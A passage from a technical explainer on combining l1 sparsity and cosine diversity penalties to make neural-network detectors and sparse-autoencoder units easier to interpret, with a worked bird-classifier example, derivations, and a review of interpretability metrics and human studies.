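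For the pair A and B, the gradient on A's four activations is (0.14, 0.14, −0.27, 0). A step of gradient descent weakens the crest detector on the two cardinals and strengthens it on the jay, although all three birds have a raised crest. The gradient on B is (0, 0, 0.41, 0), which would lower B only on picture 3, where B is already zero. So only A changes, and it moves towards A′, which is the feature absorption that an l1 penalty also encourages.

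The penalty pushes nearly identical vectors apart only weakly, although these are the pairs that most need separating. The gradient's length is $\sqrt{1-c^2}/\lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert$, so for vectors of length 1 it is 0.87 at a cosine of 0.5, 0.14 at 0.99 and zero for exact copies. *The Hidden Pitfalls of the Cosine Similarity Loss* (2024) describes the same effect in training that pulls vectors together, where, for half the range of angles, the gradient shrinks as the loss grows. Random starting weights make exact copies unlikely, but a pair that has become nearly identical separates more slowly than a pair with a cosine of 0.5. Squaring the cosine doesn't solve this, since the gradient is still 0.87 at a cosine of 0.5 and only 0.28 at 0.99.

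### Rescaling and dead detectors

Multiplying a detector's activations by a positive number multiplies the cosine's numerator and denominator by the same factor, so a network can't lower this penalty by rescaling, as it can with an l1 penalty. Rescaling can lower other diversity penalties. *WLD-Reg* (2023) notes that a network can trivially minimise a distance-based penalty by scaling its activations up and the next layer's weights down.

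Rescaling can still slow the cosine penalty down. *Deep Metric Learning with Spherical Embedding* (2020) proves that the gradient is always at right angles to the vector it acts on, so by Pythagoras's theorem each step makes the vector slightly longer. The same proof shows that the change in direction per step is inversely proportional to the square of the length, so if activations are ten times larger, their directions change a hundred times more slowly. *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) illustrates this with a plot in which the cosine becomes less steep further from the origin.

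These results concern vectors that training adjusts directly, but a detector's activations change only through its weights. The argument still applies to ReLU detectors, because multiplying a detector's incoming weights and bias by a positive number also leaves every cosine unchanged. Weight decay helps by stopping those weights from growing indefinitely.

Dead detectors add nothing to the penalty. Cosine similarity with an all-zero vector is 0/0, and programs usually add a tiny constant to the denominator, which makes it 0. If the crest detector in the bird example dies, the penalty falls from 0.41 to 0, and the other two detectors still classify all four pictures correctly. Dead detectors also dilute the average. Adding three of them to the three live ones lowers it from 0.41 to 0.08, although the live detectors haven't changed. Averaging only over pairs of live detectors prevents this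 dilution, but the penalty would still fall to 0 if the crest detector died.

In a small batch, a detector that rarely fires is hard to tell from a dead one. A detector that fires on one input in a thousand does not fire at all in about three-quarters of batches of 256 inputs, so the penalty seldom acts on it.

### Firing often and detecting the same pattern

A cosine generally ranges from −1 to 1. When activations are never negative, no product in the sum can be negative, so the cosine lies between 0 and 1. It is 0 only if the two detectors never fire on the same input. The whole penalty therefore reaches zero only if each input activates at most one detector. Each explanation would then have a single line, which rules out explanations such as "red plumage plus a crest".

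The penalty also responds to firing rates. Suppose two detectors output either 0 or 1, and each fires on a share $p$ of the inputs, independently of the other. Out of $N$ inputs, they fire together on about $p^2N$, and each vector has a length of about $\sqrt{pN}$. The cosine is therefore about

$$\frac{p^2N}{\sqrt{pN}\,\sqrt{pN}} = p .$$

If two detectors fire independently at rates $p$ and $q$, the expected cosine similarity between their activations is about $\sqrt{pq}$. It is somewhat lower if the activations vary in strength when the detectors fire, but it still rises with the firing rate. The penalty therefore pushes even unrelated detectors to fire less often, which makes it partly a sparsity penalty.

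In a large layer, this side effect can lower the average cosine more than removing duplicates does. Suppose a layer has 2,048 on/off detectors, as many as ResNet-50 has before its readout, and each fires on 30% of inputs. Each detector has one exact copy and is independent of all the others. Only 1,024 of the 2.1 million pairs are copies, so replacing every copy with an independent detector would lower the average cosine by just 0.0003. Reducing the firing rate from 30% to 29% would lower it by 0.01, about thirty times as much. A falling average cosine is therefore weak evidence that training has removed duplicates.

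Subtracting each detector's mean activation before taking the cosine gives the ordinary correlation, which is zero for independent detectors at any firing rate. For on/off detectors, it is

$$\varphi = \frac{p_{ij}-p_i\,p_j}{\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)\,p_j(1-p_j)}},$$

where $p_i$ and $p_j$ are the firing rates and $p_{ij}$ is the share of inputs on which both fire. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, uses this phi coefficient to measure how often the units of a sparse autoencoder fire together beyond chance.

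| Pair of on/off detectors | Cosine | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, each fires on 80% of inputs | 0.80 | 0 |
| Independent, each fires on 5% | 0.05 | 0 |
| Each fires on 5%, half of the firings shared | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Each fires on 50%, never together | 0 | −1 |
| Both fire on exactly the same inputs | 1 | 1 |

Cosine similarity is higher for two unrelated detectors that each fire on 80% of inputs than for two rare detectors that share half their firings. Correlation is correctly higher for the rare pair.

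Negative correlations can distort the penalty. In the bird example, the correlations are 0.58 for A and B, −0.58 for A and C, and −1 for B and C. If the penalty simply averaged these values, the −1 would cancel out a pair of duplicates elsewhere. Squaring them would penalise B and C most, even though red plumage and blue wings are the two clearest patterns in the example and never occur together. Setting negative correlations to zero avoids both problems.

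A correlation penalty also misses a detector that outputs the same value for every input, like C′. Such a detector has no variation around its mean, so its correlation with anything is 0/0 and it goes unpenalised, as a dead detector does. The plain cosine penalises C′ heavily. Subtracting the mean therefore gives a better measure of redundancy but no longer discourages dense firing, so a separate sparsity penalty has to do that.

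### Patterns that occur together

A more serious problem is that different patterns often appear in the same pictures. Suppose 40 out of 100 pictures show a bird's beak and wing, and the other 60 show neither. A perfect beak detector and a perfect wing detector fire on the same 40 pictures, so their cosine and their correlation are both 1. Their activations are identical to those of two copies of the beak detector, so both pairs get the same penalty.

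The easiest way to lower the penalty may be to divide the pictures between the two detectors. If the beak detector fires on 20 of the birds and the wing detector on the other 20, the cosine falls to 0. Doubling both readout weights restores the scores, so the classification loss stays the same. But each detector misses half the pictures that contain its pattern.

The same thing happens in the bird classifier. If training could adjust every activation freely, gradient descent on the cosine penalty alone would leave B unchanged but make A fire only on picture 3 and C only on picture 4. No two detectors would then fire together, so the penalty would be zero. The classifier could still produce every score in the original table, using readout weights on A, B and C of 0, 3 and −1 for "cardinal" and 2, −1 and 2 for "jay". However, the crest detector would no longer respond to the crests of cardinals,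 and the blue-wing detector would no longer respond to the blue wing of the crested jay.

A real detector computes its activations from its weights, so it can only divide the pictures along a difference that the earlier layers represent, such as whether a bird faces left or right. One detector might then respond to left-facing beaks and another to the wings of right-facing birds, and the top pictures for each could look coherent.

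Zhao notes that if two features always occur together in the training data, no objective based on reconstruction alone can reliably separate them without further assumptions. Class labels help only if some class has one feature without the other. For example, adding butterflies, which have wings but no beak, would make training favor separate wing and beak detectors and would also lower their cosine similarity. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) finds that, in small synthetic models, autoencoder units mix even merely correlated features when the number of active units is too high or too low.

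For images, a penalty can avoid this problem by comparing where in the picture the detectors respond, since beaks and wings occupy different places. The Feature Diversity Loss in *DINO-QPM* (2026) does this.

### Activations, incoming weights or outgoing weights

The cosine can also compare two detectors' incoming or outgoing weights. Incoming weights determine when a detector fires, and outgoing weights determine how its firing affects the next layer. These comparisons don't need a batch of data, but they don't measure how much the detectors are active on the same inputs.

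An early penalty of this kind used incoming weights. In 2019, Ayinde, Inanc and Zurada, in *Regularizing Deep Neural Networks by Enhancing Diversity in Feature Extraction*, added the squared cosine of each pair to the loss, but only for pairs whose cosine was at least τ in absolute value:

$$J=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i\neq j} m_{ij}\cos^2(\mathbf{w}_i,\mathbf{w}_j),\qquad m_{ij}=1 \text{ if } |\cos(\mathbf{w}_i,\mathbf{w}_j)|\ge\tau,\text{ otherwise } 0.$$

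The threshold τ allows legitimate overlap between detectors. For example, in a network that recognises cars and trucks, the detectors for both vehicles should be able to use the same wheel feature. With τ = 0, the penalty would push all weight vectors towards right angles with each other, which the paper describes as neither desirable nor practical in most cases.

In a network with two layers of 1,024 units trained on handwritten digits, the penalty kept the first layer's cosines roughly within the chosen limits of −0.05 and 0.05. Test error was 1.32%, compared with 1.74% for weight decay and 1.23% for dropout, which switches off random units during training. On ImageNet, the penalty lowered the error of a 34-layer network from 26.8% to 26.3%. Ayinde and colleagues aimed to improve accuracy, and their only evidence about interpretability was a visual comparison of filters, so these results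 are little evidence of whether people could read the detectors more easily.

Dissimilar incoming weights also don't guarantee dissimilar activations. If one detector takes input only from the first unit of the previous layer and another only from the second, their weight vectors have a cosine of 0. But if those two units always have the same value, the detectors are exact duplicates. A threshold could be useful for activations as well. A threshold of 0.5 would exempt independent detectors that each fire on less than half of the inputs, though the cosine between the beak and wing detectors' activations would still exceed it.

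Recent work on sparse autoencoders mostly penalises outgoing weights, which form the decoder that rebuilds the original activations. *OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) penalises high cosines between decoder vectors, and *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) penalises the squared products of every pair. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) instead pushes each unit's incoming weights towards right angles with the other units' outgoing weights, and reports far fewer dead units as a result.

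*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) argues that redundancy should be looked for in units' outgoing weights. A language model's activations cluster around a common direction, and a unit whose incoming weights pointed that way would fire on almost everything. Sparsity therefore forces incoming weights to be nearly at right angles to that direction, whatever the unit represents. The paper adds that two units with the same incoming weights always fire together, so training can merge them and reduce the sparsity penalty. Nothing in the usual objective merges units with the same outgoing weights.

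To test whether units with similar outgoing (decoder) weights have similar meanings, they had a language model describe what activates each unit and then measured how similar the descriptions were. Over 95,206 pairs from 136 autoencoders, the rank correlation between decoder similarity and description similarity was a moderate 0.42, and it was positive in 130 of the autoencoders. The test did not cover incoming weights, but their average cosine suggests that they carry some information too. It was between 0.06 and 0.14 over all pairs, and between 0.43 and 0.66 over pairs whose decoder cosine was at least 0.7. The evidence for using outgoing weights is therefore stronger than the evidence for ignoring incoming ones.

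Zhang and Wang also measured how often units with similar outgoing weights fire together, which shows what a penalty on activations would miss:

| Firing pattern of the pair | Decoder cosine at least 0.7 | Decoder cosine below 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly the same inputs | 29.9% | 2.1% |
| One mostly contained in the other | 15.3% | 1.2% |
| Partial overlap | 33.3% | 16.7% |
| Largely separate inputs | 21.5% | 80.0% |

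About a fifth of the pairs with similar outgoing weights fire on largely separate inputs, so an activation penalty would hardly affect them. Zhang and Wang call it feature sharding when several units split one direction in this way. In one autoencoder, a unit for "the" and a unit for possessives such as "whose" had a decoder cosine of 0.74, but they fired 316 and 57 times and only 7 of those firings coincided. The cosine of their firings, counted as on or off, is therefore only 0.05. Adding either unit's decoder vector to the model's activations made "aim" more likely as the next token, by similar amounts. An activation penalty rewards this same arrangement when it divides pictures between detectors, but the arrangement arose here without one.

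Sharding doesn't always make units harder to interpret, though. In another pair with similar outgoing weights, one unit detects "they" and the other detects "he" and "she". Most readers would probably see these as two useful detectors.

Outgoing weights can also mislead. In Bal's test, two units had the right outgoing weights for a pattern but never fired when it was present. Even in working units, incoming and outgoing weights can differ considerably. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found an average cosine of 0.57 between them, with the largest differences in units that resembled other units.

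Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, combine outgoing weights with activations. For each unit $i$, they find the unit $j$ with the most similar decoder vector and add

$$\rho_{ij}^2\left(\lVert\mathbf{a}_i\rVert+\lVert\mathbf{a}_j\rVert\right)$$

to the loss, where $\rho_{ij}$ is the decoder cosine, or zero if that is negative. Suppose that one pattern occurs in two inputs. If a single unit responds to both with an activation of 1, the bracket is √2 ≈ 1.41. If two units take one input each, it is 2. The term therefore discourages dividing a pattern between units, whereas a cosine penalty on activations encourages it. Beak and wing units would escape the term as long as their decoder vectors differed.

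In autoencoders with 65,536 units for the language model Gemma 2 2B, this term reduced feature absorption more than *OrtSAE* did, without worsening reconstruction. It did not significantly change how accurately written descriptions of the units predicted their activations. When Jin and colleagues removed the factor $\rho_{ij}^2$, absorption fell sharply but reconstruction became much worse. This is good evidence that a diversity penalty needs some way to avoid penalizing distinct units.

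Pushing outgoing weights apart can even make units fire together more. Levinson trained a second, smaller autoencoder to rebuild the first one's decoder vectors from a few shared parts, and penalised the first whenever this was easy. On GPT-2 large, the best setting lowered the average size of the phi coefficient, a measure of how strongly units fire together, by 7.5%, from 0.00227 to about 0.00210. That may overstate the effect, because four other autoencoders trained without the penalty averaged 0.00215. All three settings with the strongest penalty raised the coefficient, by 2.6% to 3.8%. Levinson attributes this to a strong penalty separating directions whose similarity reflects real structure in the data.

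These results don't transfer directly to the last layer of a classifier. In that layer, a detector's outgoing weights are its column of readout weights, which show which classes it supports. In the bird example, the columns for crest and red plumage are (1, 0) and (2, −1), with a cosine of 0.89, because both patterns count towards "cardinal". Penalizing this similarity would push two clearly different detectors to support different classes. With a thousand classes the columns can differ in more ways, but beak and wing detectors would still both support most of the bird classes. For detectors that feed straight into the readout, it is probably better to penalize similar activations, despite the problem of co-occurring patterns.

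## Why the two penalties are combined

An l1 penalty limits how strongly detectors fire but does not discourage duplicates. A cosine penalty discourages duplicates but does not limit how strongly detectors fire. A training loss can therefore include both, each with its own strength:

$$L=\text{classification loss}+\lambda_1\times\text{l1 penalty}+\lambda_2\times\text{cosine penalty}.$$

In the bird example, replacing the red-plumage detector B with two half-strength copies, each with B's readout weights, leaves the scores and the l1 penalty unchanged, but the cosine between the copies is 1, the highest possible value. (A squared penalty on activations would even favour the copies, because 0.5² + 0.5² is only half of 1².)

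Multiplying detector B's activations by ten and dividing its readout weights by ten leaves the scores and cosines unchanged but raises the l1 penalty from 1.75 to 6.25. A cosine penalty therefore doesn't limit how large activations are. If activations can be negative, it doesn't limit how often detectors are active either. For example, the activations (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 1, −1) have a cosine of 0, although both detectors are active on every input.

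### Why l1 can reduce duplicates after all

Classifiers usually train with weight decay as well, and two copies of a detector have two columns of readout weights. A short derivation shows how much the second copy adds to the loss, assuming that weight decay applies to the readout but not to the detectors' incoming weights, that each detector can rescale freely, and that the copies fire on exactly the same inputs.

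Let $s$ be a detector's average activation and $w$ the length of its column of readout weights. Rescaling changes both but leaves their product $t = sw$, the size of the detector's contribution, unchanged. With an l1 strength of λ and a weight-decay strength of μ, the detector costs

$$\lambda s+\mu w^2=\frac{\lambda t}{w}+\mu w^2 .$$

This is smallest when $w^3=\lambda t/2\mu$, and the cost is then

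$$3\mu\left(\frac{\lambda t}{2\mu}\right)^{2/3}.$$

The total penalty therefore grows as the 2/3 power of the contribution. Splitting one detector's contribution equally between two copies multiplies the penalty by $2\times(1/2)^{2/3}\approx 1.26$, and splitting it among ten multiplies it by 2.15. For B, $s$ is 0.5 and $w$ is √5. With λ = 0.01 and μ = 0.0001, the total penalty after the best rescaling is 0.0044 for one detector and 0.0055 for two copies.

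The same 2/3 power appears in published results on related problems. *Scalable Algorithms for Tractable Schatten Quasi-Norm Minimization* (Shang, Liu and Cheng, 2016) proves a version of the result for a product of two matrices, with an l1-type penalty on one and a squared penalty on the other. *Deep Weight Factorization* (2025) shows that squared penalties on $D$ factors of a weight act like a 2/$D$-power penalty on the weight, so three factors also give a power of 2/3.

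Whether splitting a detector into copies raises the total penalty depends on the assumption about incoming weights. Without an l1 term, weight decay on both incoming and outgoing weights gives a penalty proportional to the product of their lengths, as *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization* (2023) explains, so two half-size copies have the same penalty as one detector. With an l1 term added, the penalty for two copies is between 1 and 1.26 times that for one, and the ratio rises as l1 becomes stronger relative to weight decay.

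Weight decay penalises two duplicate detectors that serve different classes more than one shared detector. Two detectors with readout columns (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a total column length of 2, while a shared detector with the column (1, 1) has a length of 1.41. *Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks* (2023) shows that weight decay therefore favours sharing when two units have nearly the same incoming weights.

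When filters are similar but not identical, an l1 penalty tends to select any one from a highly correlated group, according to *Semantically Interpretable and Controllable Filter Sets* (Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues, 2018). The paper bases this on regression research in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net* (Zou and Hastie, 2005), and applies its own l1 penalty to an autoencoder's weights rather than its activations. The researchers considered the selection a defect and added a squared penalty, which tends to keep or drop correlated filters together. The resulting filters looked more like recognisable colours and edges, but only the researchers judged them. Keeping one filter from each group helps make explanations short, though an arbitrary choice could leave different detectors after each training run.

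The choice isn't always arbitrary, because imperfect copies can need more total activation. Suppose two units have outgoing weights of length 1 that point 30 degrees to either side of the right direction. Their sideways parts cancel, so together they can replace one correctly aligned unit, but they need 1.15 times its activation. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests this by adding an l1 penalty to TopK autoencoders for the language model GPT-2. The average overlap between the 50 most important units of autoencoders trained from different random starting points rose from 6.4% to 94.9%. This is strong evidence that the l1 penalty made the choice of units less arbitrary, though it doesn't measure the number of duplicates.

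### Removing each penalty from a text classifier

Some papers, such as *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), rely on l1 alone to reduce redundancy. An experiment with both kinds of penalty suggests that this is reasonable. In *Gated Concept Adapters*, Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026) attached 56 detectors to each of 12 layers of the language model RoBERTa and trained a readout to recognise 28 emotions from all 672. Their loss combined an l1 penalty on activations, a penalty on the squared correlation of every pair of detectors, and three other terms. They removed one term at a time and trained each version five times.

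| Training loss | Mean absolute correlation | Activation in the top 10 detectors | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification loss only | 0.250 | 6.8% | 0.450 |
| All penalties | 0.208 | 13.0% | 0.453 |
| All except l1 | 0.228 | 7.6% | 0.455 |
| All except correlation | 0.220 | 13.0% | 0.455 |

The differences in macro-F1, an accuracy score averaged over the 28 emotions, are well within the variation between runs. Removing l1 raised the correlation more than removing the correlation penalty did, and only l1 noticeably concentrated activity in a few detectors. At these strengths, l1 reduced redundancy at least as effectively as the correlation penalty, which was designed to do so, but each penalty reduced redundancy further when added to the other.

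This doesn't confirm the 2/3-power explanation. Ranjbar and colleagues used the AdamW optimiser, which by default also applies weight decay to incoming weights. Exact copies are also hard to detect from an average over about 225,000 pairs, because a layer can contain many duplicates without changing its average correlation much.

### Choosing the two strengths

Researchers choose the penalty strengths by trying several values and comparing accuracy and detector statistics on data outside the training set. No formula gives the right strengths, because the l1 penalty depends on the scale of the activations and the cosine penalty doesn't. Ranjbar and colleagues chose 0.012 for the l1 penalty and 0.003 for the cosine penalty when classifying emotions, and 0.030 and 0.008 when detecting toxic comments.

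They also multiplied all the emotion penalties by the same factor. The mean correlation was 0.248 with no penalties, and it fell to 0.229 at half the chosen strengths, 0.209 at the full strengths and 0.189 at one and a half times the strengths. Macro-F1 stayed between 0.451 and 0.454, so they could not have used it alone to decide how strong to make the penalties.

Adjusting the penalties one at a time makes their effects easier to separate. In *An interpretable prototype parts-based neural network for medical tabular data*, Karolczak and Stefanowski (2025) recommend starting with a sparsity strength of about 1, no diversity penalty and many prototypes, such as 64. They lower the sparsity strength until each prototype uses a manageable number of patient features, ideally fewer than five to seven. They then raise the diversity strength, checking that the prototypes don't become longer.

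### How strong penalties split a concept

If both penalties are too strong, training can split one concept among several narrow detectors. In the bird example, the cosine penalty falls to zero if A fires only on picture 3 and C only on picture 4. This split also lowers the l1 penalty from 1.75 to 1. Each decision then has a one-line explanation, but no detector responds to blue wings in general.

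Sparsity alone already favours units that do not fire together. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) analyses sparse autoencoders on data where one pattern occurs only together with a broader one, as red plumage occurs only with a crest in the bird data. It finds that units that never fire together are stable, while a separate unit for each pattern is not. Feature absorption is then a form of splitting in which one unit covers the cases that the narrower units leave out, such as "crest but not red".

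A cosine penalty on activations adds to this pressure. Under l1 alone, splitting a detector's activity between two copies incurs the same penalty as splitting its inputs between two narrow detectors. The cosine penalty discourages the copies but not the narrow detectors, since these never fire together. Weight decay on the readout discourages both. Each half makes half the contribution, so under the 2/3-power rule the penalty rises by 26% in either case. Raising λ₂ after the copies have gone can therefore do more harm than good. A useful check is whether a detector still fires on most inputs that contain its pattern.

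How units split up patterns depends on what the cosine penalty compares. Korznikov and colleagues combined sparsity with a cosine penalty on outgoing weights in autoencoders for the language model Gemma 2 2B. With 70 active units per input, feature absorption fell by 65% compared with conventional sparse autoencoders. Composition, in which one unit merges independent patterns such as "red" and "square", fell by 15%. An automated interpretability score stayed about the same, so the penalty improved how the units divided up the patterns, with no sign that individual units became easier to describe.

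### Sparse, nearly orthogonal weights

The idea of combining sparsity and diversity is older than these autoencoders. Xie, Zhang and Xing (2017), in *Learning Less-Overlapping Representations*, applied it to weight vectors, hoping that each vector would use its own small set of input features. Their penalty is

$$\Omega=\operatorname{tr}(G)-\log\det(G)+\gamma\sum_i\lVert\mathbf{w}_i\rVert_1 ,$$

where $G$ is the table of dot products between the weight vectors. The terms containing $G$ are smallest when the vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, and γ sets how much the l1 term counts. Unlike a cosine penalty, whose push fades as two vectors become identical, the log-determinant term pushes harder. For two vectors of length 1, its push is about 12 times as strong at a cosine of 0.99 as at 0.5.

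Neither the orthogonality penalty nor the l1 penalty is enough by itself to keep vectors from using the same features. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal but use the same two features, and two sparse vectors can use the same few features. Xie and colleagues measured overlap as the number of features that two vectors share divided by the number that at least one of them uses. In their test on newsgroup posts, with 50 vectors and a vocabulary of 1,000 words, overlap stayed at its maximum of 1 under the orthogonality penalty alone. Using both penalties gave less overlap than using l1 alone at the same strength.

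The researchers tested interpretability by listing the words used by nine example vectors, such as "crime, guns" and "bible, moral". The lists are short and don't share words, but the researchers chose the examples and named the topics themselves. They didn't show the lists to other readers or compare them with lists from the l1 penalty alone, so the test is weak evidence of better interpretability.

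Classification accuracy on the newsgroup posts was 59.2% with neither penalty, 60.6% with l1 alone, 60.5% with orthogonality alone and 61.2% with both. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, a convolutional network's error was 3.89% with neither penalty, 3.65% with orthogonality alone and 3.60% with both. Using both penalties rather than orthogonality alone therefore meant five fewer errors per 10,000 pictures.

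These penalties act on weights, so they limit which features a detector uses but not how often it fires. A detector that uses only the word "people" can still fire on a large share of documents. The newsgroup model also had an l1 penalty on activations, but every version had it, so the comparison shows only the effect of the weight penalties.

### Sparse prototypes for medical records

Karolczak and Stefanowski built MEDIC, a classifier for tables of patient data. It divides each laboratory value into three ranges and uses learned masks to select small groups of features. It measures how far each group is from a set of prototypes, which are typical combinations taken from real patients. The readout combines each prototype's distance to its closest group.

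MEDIC applies its penalties to masks and prototypes, so it doesn't test penalties on activations. The l1 penalty on the masks shortens the description of each prototype but doesn't reduce the number of prototypes that affect a decision. The diversity penalty is minus the average distance between prototypes, and it doesn't compare which patients each prototype responds to.

MEDIC's accuracy is close to that of standard methods. Its geometric mean of sensitivity (the share of positive cases identified) and specificity (the share of negative cases identified) was 0.689 on cirrhosis, 1.000 on chronic kidney disease and 0.737 on diabetes. The best competing methods scored 0.684, 1.000 and 0.745. The datasets contain only 312, 158 and 768 patients, so these differences are too small to rank the methods. Karolczak and Stefanowski report no ablation of either penalty, so their separate effects are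 unknown.

The diversity penalty didn't prevent duplicates. The best cirrhosis model had room for 52 prototypes but contained only 14 different ones. The best kidney disease model had 10 different prototypes out of 40, and the best diabetes model had 8 out of 44. Karolczak and Stefanowski interpret the repetition as a sign that the model doesn't learn unnecessary patterns. That may be right, but a reader still has to merge the repeated prototypes to understand a decision.

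Short descriptions also didn't guarantee faithful explanations. In the published example, a patient has a similarity of 0.846 to a prototype with four conditions: no enlarged liver, no spider-like blood vessels on the skin, high cholesterol and high copper. The patient meets only the second condition. A doctor who assumed from the high similarity that the patient met all four would misread the case.

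## How interpretability is measured, and whether sparse units score higher

Some researchers measure interpretability by counting the lines in an explanation. Others estimate how easy it is to tell what a detector responds to, and a few test whether people can predict what a detector or a classifier will do. These methods measure different things, so their results can disagree.

### Counting active detectors

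The simplest measure is the number of detectors that contribute to a decision. For class $k$ and input $x$, it is

$$n_k(x)=\#\{\,j : w_{kj}\,a_j(x)\neq 0\,\}.$$

This number is 2 for the cardinal score of picture 1 in the bird example. Papers on sparse autoencoders usually report L0, the average number of active units per input, which ignores readout weights.

The count is the same whether a contribution is 0.001 or 5, and whether or not anyone can tell what the detectors respond to. The average can also be low even when some units fire almost constantly. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* reports that only 0.02% to 0.04% of units in a typical sparse autoencoder fired on more than 90% of inputs, but in the worst case 10% did. Such units turn up in nearly every explanation, so they do little to distinguish one decision from another.

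### Clarity, polysemanticity and redundancy

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* defines three scores based on the images that activate each detector most. The method, SemanticLens, crops each image to the part that matters for the activation. A separate vision model then turns the crop into a vector, called an embedding, so that similar images get similar vectors. Clarity is the average cosine over all pairs of a detector's $n$ top images:

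$$\text{clarity}=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\cos(\mathbf{v}_i,\mathbf{v}_j).$$

For polysemanticity, a clustering algorithm divides the images into two groups, $G_1$ and $G_2$, and the score compares the sums of their embeddings:

$$\text{polysemanticity}=1-\cos\Big(\sum_{i\in G_1}\mathbf{v}_i,\ \sum_{i\in G_2}\mathbf{v}_i\Big).$$

A detector with two sharp themes can have the same clarity as a detector with one loose theme. Suppose a detector's top 20 images are ten of lipsticks and ten of wild boars, with identical embeddings within each group and a cosine similarity of 0.1 between the groups. Its clarity is 0.53 and its polysemanticity is 0.90. A second detector whose top images all have a cosine similarity of 0.53 with one another has the same clarity, but its polysemanticity is only 0.08.

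Redundancy uses the average embedding $\mathbf{m}_k$ of each detector's top images. It finds the most similar other detector for each of the $m$ detectors and averages these similarities:

$$\text{redundancy}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k}\max_{j\neq k}\cos(\mathbf{m}_k,\mathbf{m}_j).$$

This makes it much more sensitive to duplicates than an average over all pairs. In a layer of 2,048 detectors that each have one exact copy, the copies hardly affect the average cosine of the activations, but the redundancy score is 1. However, detectors with similar images can have different functions. The SemanticLens paper gives the example of zebra stripes and boarfish stripes, which look alike but may serve very different purposes in a classifier that has to tell the two animals apart.

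All three scores leave out the inputs on which a detector fires weakly or not at all. A beak detector that fires only on left-facing birds could have perfect clarity and still miss half of all beaks. The scores also depend on the vision model's measure of similarity, so a detector for an abstract pattern may get a low clarity score even if people could learn to recognise the pattern. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) proposes a score that needs neither an outside embedding model nor concept labels.

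### Descriptions, labelled regions and human predictions

Automated interpretation scores test whether a written description predicts when a unit fires. A language model first describes the unit from examples that activate it. It then uses the description to predict which of $M$ new examples activate the unit. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives the score as the share of correct predictions,

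$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i=y_i],$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if the unit fires on example $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $\hat{y}_i$ is the prediction. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses 20 new examples per unit, ten that activate it and ten that don't, so guessing scores 0.5.

A balanced test like this can overstate how well a description fits a unit that rarely fires. Suppose a description is right about 90% of the active examples and 90% of the silent ones, for a score of 0.9. If the unit fires on one input in a thousand, fewer than 1% of the inputs that fit the description activate it. Testing on randomly chosen inputs would be worse, because predicting "silent" every time would score 99.9%.

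A high score also doesn't show that a unit reflects something the network learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found similar scores for sparse autoencoders trained on ordinary language models and on models with random weights. Some units may be easy to describe only because the input text has simple patterns.

Agreement with labelled regions requires pictures in which people have outlined objects, parts and textures. Network Dissection, which *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) describes as probably the first method for comparing interpretability across models, matches each convolutional filter with these outlines. If $R$ is the region where the filter responds strongly and $M$ is the region labelled with a concept, their agreement is

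$$\frac{|R\cap M|}{|R\cup M|},$$

the shared area divided by the total area that they cover. A network's score is the number of filters that agree with some concept above a threshold. Unlike clarity, this measure tests where in the picture a filter responds, but it can't recognise a concept that nobody labelled. In the image model CLIP, for example, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, found units for clip art and game renderings, which were missing from the large list of class names they used as labels.

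The most direct measure is how well people can predict a unit's behaviour. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) showed participants nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, then asked them which of two new images activated it more. The study covered 767 units in nine vision models, with about 30 people judging each unit. Participants chose correctly about 80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

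That result came from the easiest version of the task, in which the new images also produced extreme activations. Accuracy fell sharply when the researchers used images from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations. The participants evidently understood much less about the units' ordinary behaviour than one would infer from the 80%.

In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a model of image similarity. For each new image $q$, they computed $\Delta(q)$, its average similarity to the strongly activating examples minus its average similarity to the weakly activating ones. The estimated probability of a correct choice is

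$$\sigma\big(\alpha\,[\Delta(q^+)-\Delta(q^-)]\big),$$

where $q^+$ is the correct image, $q^-$ is the other one, σ is a function that turns any number into a probability, and α sets how confident the estimate is. Averaged over 20 tasks per unit, the score had a correlation of 0.80 with human accuracy. Noise in the human answers would limit even a perfect score to about 0.82. The researchers then used the score to select the easiest and hardest untested units in two networks. As predicted, 236 new participants did much better on the easy units. This is strong evidence that the score can replace people on this particular task.

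Predicting how one unit will respond is still easier than following a whole decision. Two studies come closer to testing whether people can follow a whole decision. Wong and colleagues asked people to predict which image a network would score highest, and a later study tested a penalised classifier with eye doctors.

### Checking the SemanticLens scores against people

SemanticLens reports three studies run on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do short tasks for pay. Each study took about 15 minutes and paid $2 plus a bonus for good performance. The paper reports "over 218 participants", and across the three studies, 218 of 306 results passed its quality checks.

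| Score tested | What participants did | Results kept |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity between detectors | Found the odd one out among three sets of images and rated how similar it was to the others | 59 of 108 |
| Clarity | Chose the clearer of two sets and rated how clear single sets were | 74 of 90 |
| Polysemanticity | Said whether a set of 20 images had one theme, two, three or more, or none | 85 of 108 |

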